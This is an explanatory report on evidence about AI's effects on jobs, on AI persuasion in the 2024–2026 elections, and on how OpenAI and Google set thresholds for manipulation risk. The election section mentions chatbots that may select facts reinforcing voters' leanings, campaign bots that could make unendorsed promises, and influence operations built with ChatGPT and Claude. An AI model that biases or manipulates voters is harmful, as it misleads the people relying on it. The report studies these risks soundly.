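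Job losses can also fall on contractors. Outside companies employed most of Klarna's support agents, so a cut in their work would not appear in Klarna's headcount. Hiring at other companies is just as hard to see from inside one firm, and a support agent who loses a job may soon find another.

Studies of established firms miss AI's effect on whether new firms are started. A translator who would have opened an agency may not bother if clients already use AI, and the people that agency would have employed do not appear in any workplace study. AI may also let someone start a business that would once have needed more staff than the founder could afford.

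The firms and workers in these studies are also keener on AI than most. The company that He and colleagues studied had already embraced AI, and its early adopters were far more productive than their coworkers even before they started using it. Comparing each developer with their own past accounts for that difference, but the result still describes people who chose to use AI. Workers whose employers make them use it may gain less. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

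## Employment, hiring and pay statistics

US payroll records up to mid-2026 show no widespread job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in those occupations has fallen since late 2022, while employment in other occupations has grown. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused.

### How the comparison works

Most studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers sort occupations by exposure to AI, measure how employment in each group has changed since it spread, and subtract one change from the other. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, cancels out.

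*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the remaining occupations. The gap is 21 percentage points, and it leaves employment in the most exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (890 workers instead of 1,100 for every 1,000 in November 2022).

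The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the groups grew at similar rates before AI arrived.

A gap can also exaggerate job losses. If each group started with 1,000 workers and 50 people moved from exposed to less exposed occupations, the groups would have 950 and 1,050 workers, a gap of 10 percentage points, although everyone still had a job. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, and total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%.

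### The gap among young workers

The shortfall has grown since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025, but by less than their headline figures suggest. They first reported 13%, then 16% that November after adding two more months of data. Both figures adjust for shocks to individual firms, but the 19% does not. On the simpler measure without this adjustment, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The firm-adjusted estimates still point to a decline in employment, but they became less stable when the researchers improved their data.

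The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now tracks these trends monthly. The October 2026 update compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Most exposed: average yearly change since November 2022 | Least exposed: average yearly change since November 2022 | Most exposed: past year | Least exposed: past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
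| Women | −4.5% | +1.3% | −5.4% | −3.6% |
| Men | −2.5% | +2.7% | −3.1% | +1.1% |

Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is falling faster than before. But the gap between the most and least exposed jobs has been widening more slowly, especially among women, because employment in the least exposed jobs has weakened too. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the least exposed fifth of occupations accounts for only about 6% of employment in the sample.

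Some details of the ADP data fit the idea that AI is responsible for the fall in young workers' employment. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, as one would expect if AI replaces beginners' work but not experience. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly work through tasks with Claude.

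The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but employers have hired fewer young people into those occupations. Hiring and departures have slowed across the US labour market, which hurts people looking for a first job whether or not AI is involved.

### Occupations open to substitution

*AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), a European Central Bank analysis, finds a large gap among US workers of all ages. Its index assigns a lower risk of substitution to occupations where AI is likely to complement workers. A programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed to AI, for example, but the teacher is at lower risk.

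Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations, such as graphic design, and rose by 13% in low-risk ones, such as electrical work. After adjusting for differences between industries, Moder and Pommer estimate a gap of about 15 percentage points.

That gap is weaker evidence about chatbots than its size suggests. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's launch and includes the pandemic, and the index covers older kinds of AI, such as image recognition. The gap grew faster after the launch, but Moder and Pommer did not measure whether employers in these occupations had adopted AI.

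### Pay and graduates' first jobs

Pay within exposed jobs has changed little. Moder and Pommer found no significant difference in wage growth between high-risk and low-risk occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries, but their ADP salary data omit bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some exposed occupations.

Young people may still earn less because they end up in worse jobs. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured exposure to AI by college major, using the jobs that graduates of each major usually enter. One advantage over tracking occupations is that a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop still counts as exposed. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, employment among the most exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly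 because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an analysis by the investment firm Apollo, reaches the opposite conclusion on both jobs and pay. It found no effect on employment but 6.7% lower real wage growth in exposed occupations. For service workers the figure was 24.3%, which seems too large for AI to have caused by 2025 and is more likely due to something else that affected low-paid workers after the pandemic.

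### Studies that find little or no effect

Unemployment among recent US graduates is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so summer is a good time to look for signs that AI is keeping many of them out of work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four years. They found no spike in graduate unemployment and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the result.

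In October 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also tracks the mix of occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations at greatest risk. Changes in the mix still did not clearly coincide with AI's arrival.

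Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. Their 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result also held for heavy users and early-career jobs. AI users moved into better-paid occupations more often, but too few moved to change average earnings.

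In Denmark, as in the US, employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen behind. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that this gap was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, which is some of the best evidence against blaming AI for it. The same review describes a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found the opposite, with junior employment falling sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, so those that did may already have been planning to hire fewer juniors.

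### Other reasons for weak hiring

The pandemic is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier rise. Exposed occupations were back to their 2018–2019 relative position by November 2022, and a simple reversal should have ended then.

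However, the relative decline averaged about 5 points a year both from mid-2020 to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and after it. Whatever caused the earlier decline may have continued. AI was also an unlikely cause at first, because even GPT-4o, released in 2024, was too unreliable to save money on the average GDPval task. According to the Stanford dashboard's notes, non-AI factors probably drove the declines before 2024.

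Higher interest rates probably explain less. They discourage hiring by making borrowing more expensive, and the US central bank began raising them in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at 18 points, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on data from before 2020 that mainly capture effects on goods-producing industries.

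Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in junior hiring. Employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person, and people can do many of the jobs exposed to AI from home. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work could account for the fall. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

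Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation narrows the gap most, from 18 points to 9. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of recent graduates, so employers may value them less for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it could do more harm in occupations with many graduates, and the adjustment would then remove part of AI's effect.

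Separating occupations by education gives mixed evidence on whether AI exposure reduces young people's employment. In occupations with few college graduates, young workers still do worse where exposure is higher, and poor college education cannot explain that gap. In occupations where most workers are graduates, young people's employment has fallen overall, but exposure makes little difference.

### Why the studies disagree

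The choice of exposure measure is probably not the main reason the findings differ. EIG (2025), a US think tank, found no overall effect and got similar results with five different measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried five alternatives, and with each one, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 10% to 13%. But the contrast between the two kinds of Claude use suggests that it does matter whether a measure distinguishes automating work from helping workers do it.

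Age groups matter more, and the Yale and Stanford results can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample, and just over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations. The shortfall among those exposed young workers is therefore less than 1% of all employment. Yale's analysis of the whole workforce could easily miss an effect of that size.

The ADP data also measure employment by occupation, while Fairlie and Wu measure unemployment. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café would be absent from the ADP count of programmers but counted as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data. Their comparison with young people without degrees could also hide an effect of AI, because some of those people work in exposed jobs too.

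The results from ADP may not apply to the whole country. The sample has too many large firms, and it follows only firms that existed throughout the period, so it excludes young people who found work at new companies. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. A change in how the government estimates the population explains part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

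The estimates are uncertain enough that several of them are compatible. The table shows the range of effects consistent with each source. The first three rows compare employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Evidence | Period | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP records, no adjustments | November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
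| ADP records, adjusted for interest rates, education and remote work | November 2022 to June 2026 | −8 points | −19 to +3 |
| American Community Survey | 2022 to 2024 | −2 points | −6 to +1 |
| Danish records, effect on earnings and hours | First two years after ChatGPT | About zero | Within 2% of zero |

The fully adjusted ADP estimate is therefore consistent with AI having no effect, or one as large as the unadjusted gap. The Danish estimate is much more precise, but it only covers the period before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. It also compares people who use AI with people who don't, so it would miss any harm that both groups suffered equally.

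Fairlie and Wu could have missed a moderate rise in unemployment. Suppose a survey reached 1,500 recent graduates each summer and 8% were unemployed. The change from the average of four earlier summers would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a comparison with another group would have a wider one. If the most exposed majors accounted for a fifth of graduates, the 5-point fall in employment that Orr and colleagues found would amount to only 1 point among all graduates.

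### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

US employers attributed 101,743 announced job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). The firm, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, has counted such announcements since 2023. Employers attributed about 23% of all announced cuts to AI, more than to market and economic conditions. The six-month total for AI was higher than that of the previous three years combined.

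The number equals only about 0.06% of the roughly 160 million US jobs, and US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The monthly figures also vary widely. Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* reports that employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May. The June figure was 14,029.

Employers who want to impress investors may overstate AI's role in job cuts. *AI & Jobs*, by the campaign group TechEquity, argues that many companies were correcting pandemic over-hiring and that their financial filings show this. Technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic, announced 139,156 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to HR Dive (2026).

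A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI that cannot do the work. According to CME Group (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, said that whether or not the jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". Jobs cut to pay for computer chips are lost because of AI, but these losses do not show that AI has reached any particular level of ability.

The count includes plans that employers may later change, as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia did with its customer-service cuts. It also doesn't account for jobs that AI creates or people who soon find other work. The Center for AI Safety, which estimates lost wages from these announcements, acknowledges the same omissions in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026).

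But the count can also be far too low. It misses companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, end a contract with an outside call centre, or call their cuts a "restructuring" to avoid bad publicity. Challenger's count would miss most of the gap among young workers even if AI had caused all of it, because that gap comes from reduced hiring.

### What passing a threshold would look like

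AI that saves money only when someone checks its work should reduce junior hiring first, because experienced staff can do the checking. Once AI is reliable enough to work alone, employers could also do without experienced staff, so hiring should fall and departures should rise. The ADP data fit the first pattern but not the second. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study that suggests higher layoff rates among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

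The timing of a fall in employment may not help much in telling whether AI caused it. If AI's abilities rise gradually, as Mertens and colleagues found on text-based tasks, and each firm has its own break-even rate, employment would fall slowly and without a clear break, much like the decline that began in 2020.

Comparing similar employers would be a better test. If firms that adopted AI cut employment more than otherwise similar firms that did not, while selling just as much, weak demand could not explain the difference. The ADP data allow only a rough version of this test. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But the states that use Claude most may also be states where technology companies overhired during the pandemic.

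Pay data would help show what kind of change AI is causing. When software takes over only part of a job, Autor and Thompson expect employment and pay to move in opposite directions. If both fell in an occupation, among experienced workers as well as beginners, while demand for its output did not fall, that would be strong evidence that AI could replace the people who do that work.

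## AI persuasion in elections and influence campaigns

Campaigns, voters and foreign propagandists used AI in the elections of 2024 to 2026. Companies and researchers have often counted the messages and sometimes the people who read or answered them, but have rarely measured whether any votes changed.

### Campaign texts written by AI

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used language models to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a campaign gives the model approved material and tells it how to engage people. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Although he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology in his campaign.

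NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One product, IONCandidate, answers in the candidate's voice, using the campaign's platform, the candidate's voting record and approved messages. CMOtech US reports that the product passes sensitive conversations to staff and adds each exchange to the campaign's file on that voter. A conversation can therefore help the campaign decide whom to canvass and what to say to them, even if it persuades nobody.

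Few voters reply to political chatbots. In April 2026 Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%, almost exactly the rate at which Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement produced conversations. If the chats moved respondents' votes by 3 points, Taylor gained about 300 votes in a race she won easily. The group gave no measurement of the effect.

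Companies that sell these systems quote higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Santalucia also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. These figures are consistent if "conversations" means only the longer exchanges. Subtext, which helped build IONCandidate, said that 2% of nearly 71,000 texts got a response in a campaign that used the product.

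Nobody knows how many campaigns used AI this way, since many prefer not to say. Convos, which supplied the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about 50 by mid-2026. Some texting firms refuse to use AI because a hostile voter could get the bot to say something appalling in the candidate's name. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, adds that the bot might make promises the campaign does not endorse. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant.

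Ordinary campaign texts are a useful benchmark, and they raise turnout only slightly (Northeastern University, *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*). An AI that answers questions may do better with the 1 or 2 percent of recipients who reply, but it has no extra effect on the rest.

Campaigns also put AI-generated material into advertisements, which reach people whether or not they respond. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 such advertisements and more than $137 million in spending on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes the project as calling its count "almost certainly" too low. One advertisement showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America".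 But campaigns paid to reach most of this audience, and would have reached it with conventional footage too. The spending shows how quickly campaigns adopted AI, but does not show whether an AI-generated scene changes more votes than an actor or a doctored photograph.

### Voters who asked chatbots for advice

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October found that only 8% were using chatbots to find information about the elections, although about half of adults use chatbots (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

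Other surveys give higher figures because they asked broader questions or asked about intentions. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found that 15% of voters expected to seek information from chatbots. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, cited by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race. Twice as many had already received election details from an AI summary above their search results, many of them without intending to consult AI.

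Among the 8% of U.S. adults who use AI chatbots for election information, 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is about 3% of all U.S. adults, or some 8 million people. More of the chatbot users wanted to learn candidates' positions (76%) or check something they had heard (71%).

Chatbots have become better at answering questions about how to vote. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that AI experts and election officials had tested popular chatbots and warned that their false answers could disenfranchise voters. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, and none in early 2026. However, in early 2026 ChatGPT omitted declared candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running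 for governor, mostly because Arizona's crowded field kept changing.

A study by the company Forum AI found much worse results. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The results probably differ because States United asked mostly about matters like registration deadlines, which can be checked on an official website, while news questions involve contested and recent events. A chatbot can therefore give a voter the correct polling date but misreport what a candidate did.

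Chatbots seldom need to name a candidate to influence how someone votes. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on behaviour, warns that a chatbot may select facts that reinforce the way someone already leans. If this is the usual bias, it will harden opinions on both sides and produce little net shift. A bias towards one party would affect results more, and outsiders can't easily rule it out because AI companies do not disclose how they train their models or choose sources.

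In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers are studying whether AI tools' answers about elections are systematically biased. They found that answers can vary by user, but thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias. The political scientist Yamil Velez also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably favour more vocal candidates, because the tools draw on whatever is online. That would matter most in minor races, where voters have few other sources of information.

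Campaigns are paying attention to how chatbots describe candidates. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advises campaigns to write detailed issue pages, because chatbots draw on campaign websites, and to remember that old YouTube interviews may resurface in answers. Groups on both the left and the right now track how models describe candidates, so their efforts may partly cancel out.

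Good advice can also help voters without moving them towards a party. Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 to use a chatbot that explained where the parties stood on their priorities. Macdonald (2026) reports that they learned a lot but did not become more likely to adopt a party. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes another experiment, with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used an AI guide built on non-partisan data chose candidates closer to their own policy views than people who used their usual sources did.

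### The reach of model makers

No campaign can match the reach of a company that runs a popular assistant. According to surveys cited by States United, 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. If people replied to texts at the rate seen in Wisconsin, a campaign would have to text billions of them to start as many conversations as ChatGPT has US users.

A company can also change what all these people see with one decision. Around 2 February 2026, while States United was collecting data, Google AI began answering many election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. The summaries had mentioned an official state election site 55.6% of the time, but the lists had no text that could recommend one. Tests suggested that Google AI still wrote summaries on other subjects. The change was presumably a product decision with no partisan purpose,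 but a company could use the same control to favour a candidate.

### Influence operations

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) says that the operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and that legitimate outlets published some of them. Most such operations achieve less than this, since a legitimate outlet already has readers who trust it. It is unknown how many people read the stories or whether any changed their minds.

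In 2025, Anthropic described a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries. The business used Claude to write for more than 100 fake personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operator was aiming for long-term relationships, which a count of viral posts would not measure.

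Follower counts are a poor measure of an influence campaign's reach. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that accounts probably run from Russia had used ChatGPT to write German-language posts about Germany's federal election that year. One of the operation's X accounts had about 27,000 followers, but some of these may have been fake, and few people see everything an account posts. OpenAI found little sign that the material spread beyond where the operators posted it.

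In May 2025 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, attributed 77 operations since August 2023 to a Russian network known as Storm-1516. The network used AI to make some of its fake videos and recordings, but also hired actors. Some of its stories drew millions of views, often after real influencers repeated them. VIGINUM documented how widely the stories circulated but did not show that they changed votes.

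These reports are incomplete. An AI company sees only what people do with its own models, and a careful operator can run an open model on private computers, so the operations that companies catch may be the clumsier ones. Companies also want credit for catching operations, and governments may have political reasons to publicise an enemy's interference, so the reports could exaggerate the danger as well as understate it.

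Propagandists can also try to reach voters through chatbots' answers. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, notes in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that propagandists can exploit subjects with little reliable information online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false foreign narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with a search engine, but propaganda can still get through in the remaining quarter of cases.

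### The warnings about 2024

Reviews found much less AI disinformation in the 2024 elections than experts had warned of. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls warnings that 2024 would be the "first AI election" and that fakes could flood voters' feeds. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections.

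Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, as when candidates used AI to translate a speech or improve a video. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. A human impressionist could have recorded even the fake Biden call in New Hampshire.

The most dramatic case of alleged interference depended little on AI. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-figure support in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The constitutional court annulled the vote after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Their files focused on networks of accounts and paid influencers, and did not establish how many of Georgescu's votes came from the campaign.

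These reviews are good evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections. They are much weaker evidence about 2026, because they mostly counted false or synthetic content. They would not have counted a chatbot that persuaded someone with accurate facts in a private conversation.

### Overstated or undetected?

Sceptics of AI persuasion have a strong case on campaign texts and fake accounts. Few people reply, and even the most successful operations can show only that their material was published or viewed, not that it won votes. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots at all "outside of controlled, experimental settings." Nobody has identified an election result that AI persuasion changed, despite two election cycles of warnings.

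Polls could not have detected a shift of a few tenths of a point. A poll needs a random sample of about 107,000 people for a margin of error of 0.3 points, and Pew's survey of 5,273 had a margin of 1.5. A larger sample does not fix errors caused by unrepresentative respondents, and Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns of fake respondents and surveys made up by AI. A shift of 0.3 points could decide a close state, but it would look like ordinary polling error.

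Observed reach at least suggests which routes could produce such a shift. The table assumes that the people reached are as likely to vote as everyone else, and that the effect lasts until they vote.

| How AI reaches voters | Share reached | Net shift needed among them to move the whole vote by 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to a campaign's AI text, if it texted every voter | 0.9% | 33 points |
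| Asking a chatbot for help in choosing | 3% | 9 points |
| Asking a chatbot for any election information | 8% | 4 points |
| Seeing election details in an AI search summary | 40% | 0.8 points |

A shift of 33 points is unrealistic. Even 4 points would be a lot for an assistant that merely leans, since chatbots that argued openly for a US presidential candidate moved people by about 4 points or less. Search summaries are a more realistic route because a consistent lean would need to move readers by less than a point, although the summaries are short and probably persuade each reader very little. Chatbots could also become a serious route if their use for election information grows from 8% towards the half of adults who already use them.

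### Why causes are hard to trace

Even a large change in votes would not show what caused it. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's 2026 primary for governor and came third. A case study shared with NOTUS attributes this partly to unflattering answers from chatbots. But the chatbots drew on public information about Steyer, a billionaire running as a champion of affordability, and voters could have read it and reached the same view on their own. The case study would need to show that people who asked a chatbot turned away from Steyer more than similar people who did not.

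Voters who research a ballot with a chatbot are difficult to match with similar people who don't. Chatbot users are younger than other adults, and anyone researching a ballot is more likely to be undecided, so they might change their minds more often even without a chatbot. Campaigns aim their texts at undecided voters because those voters might change their minds. Because ballots are secret, researchers can look up who voted but have to ask people whom they voted for.

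Random assignment solves the first problem. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment in which researchers sent videos, texts and postcards about election security to roughly half of about 148,000 Texas voters. They could check turnout for everyone, but surveyed only about 6,400 people on whether the campaign had increased their trust.

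Experiments on AI texting need a more careful design because so few people reply. Suppose Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its 1.1 million voters and compared turnout between the two halves. If talking with the chatbot raised a person's chance of voting by 10 percentage points, turnout among everyone texted would rise by only 0.09 points, too little to detect with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Texting everyone and then randomly assigning those who reply to either the campaign's chatbot or one that talks about something else would work better. With 10,000 replies, the margin of error would be about 2 points, small enough to detect the 10-point effect. Campaigns already have the lists and software to do this, though they have little reason to publish the results.

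Platforms hold the most useful records on influence operations. They can estimate how many real people saw a post, how often, and in which districts. Researchers could then survey people who saw the post and similar people who did not, although this comparison would provide weaker evidence than an experiment.

To measure the effect of assistants, researchers would need to know how many people asked about a contest, what answers they got and which version of the model gave them. Only AI companies have those records. During the 2024 campaign, an MIT team put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). But the team had to guess what voters were asking and could not see what they did next. Volunteers could help fill these gaps by sharing their chat histories, letting researchers look up whether they had voted,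 and answering a survey about their choices.

Companies could learn more from experiments that randomly vary something harmless, such as whether an answer about a ballot measure is a summary or a list of links, but it would be wrong to make a real assistant favour a candidate. Google's switch in February came close to such an experiment, because summaries returned on some days before disappearing again. To reliably detect a one-percentage-point difference in votes, a company would need about 39,000 voters in each group, a tiny fraction of the people who use ChatGPT or read Google's summaries.

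## Thresholds set by AI companies and regulators

Google, OpenAI and the European Union all list manipulation by AI among the severe risks they manage, but most of their thresholds for it are too vague to test by experiment. Neither the leading companies' safety frameworks nor the main AI laws set any threshold for labour displacement.

### OpenAI's levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) set four levels of persuasive ability. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion had been rare because it took people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost. It therefore defined the first three levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

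| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Release |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Further development, but no release |
| Critical | Enough to get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Neither |

These limits applied after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a very persuasive model if it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

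In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text as barely "medium" for persuasion risk. The model's articles and chats were no more persuasive than human ones overall, but they were more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons. For later models, OpenAI also asked raters to compare AI replies with people's replies from an online debating forum. This test measures only how persuasive a reply seems.

Researchers can test for the medium level by recruiting ordinary people and comparing them with the model. By 2026 AI had passed that level and was beating elite debaters in typed conversations. The high level is much harder to test. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent", and such a person's influence would come partly from fame and followers, which play no part in a conversation between strangers. It is therefore unknown whether today's models would have been too persuasive to release under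 the 2023 rules. They probably fall short of the critical level, since even the AI that beat the debaters won over only 48% of the people who had disagreed with it, on questions where changing sides had no consequences for them.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. To be on the list, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

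- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm was not possible with the tools of 2021
- the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

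OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion failed to meet. The most likely are severity, because a manipulated election might not kill anyone, and novelty, because governments were already running propaganda campaigns in 2021. Measurability would be a weak reason, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot, whereas they cannot let novices try to build a biological weapon.

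OpenAI again recognised manipulation as a risk in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers influence operations and election interference under "harmful manipulation". It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks it covers, such as hacking, but none for manipulation, and OpenAI has published no level of persuasive ability at which it must act. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

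### Google's manipulation level

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current wording, in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the level exploratory.

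Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to detect when a model is approaching it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

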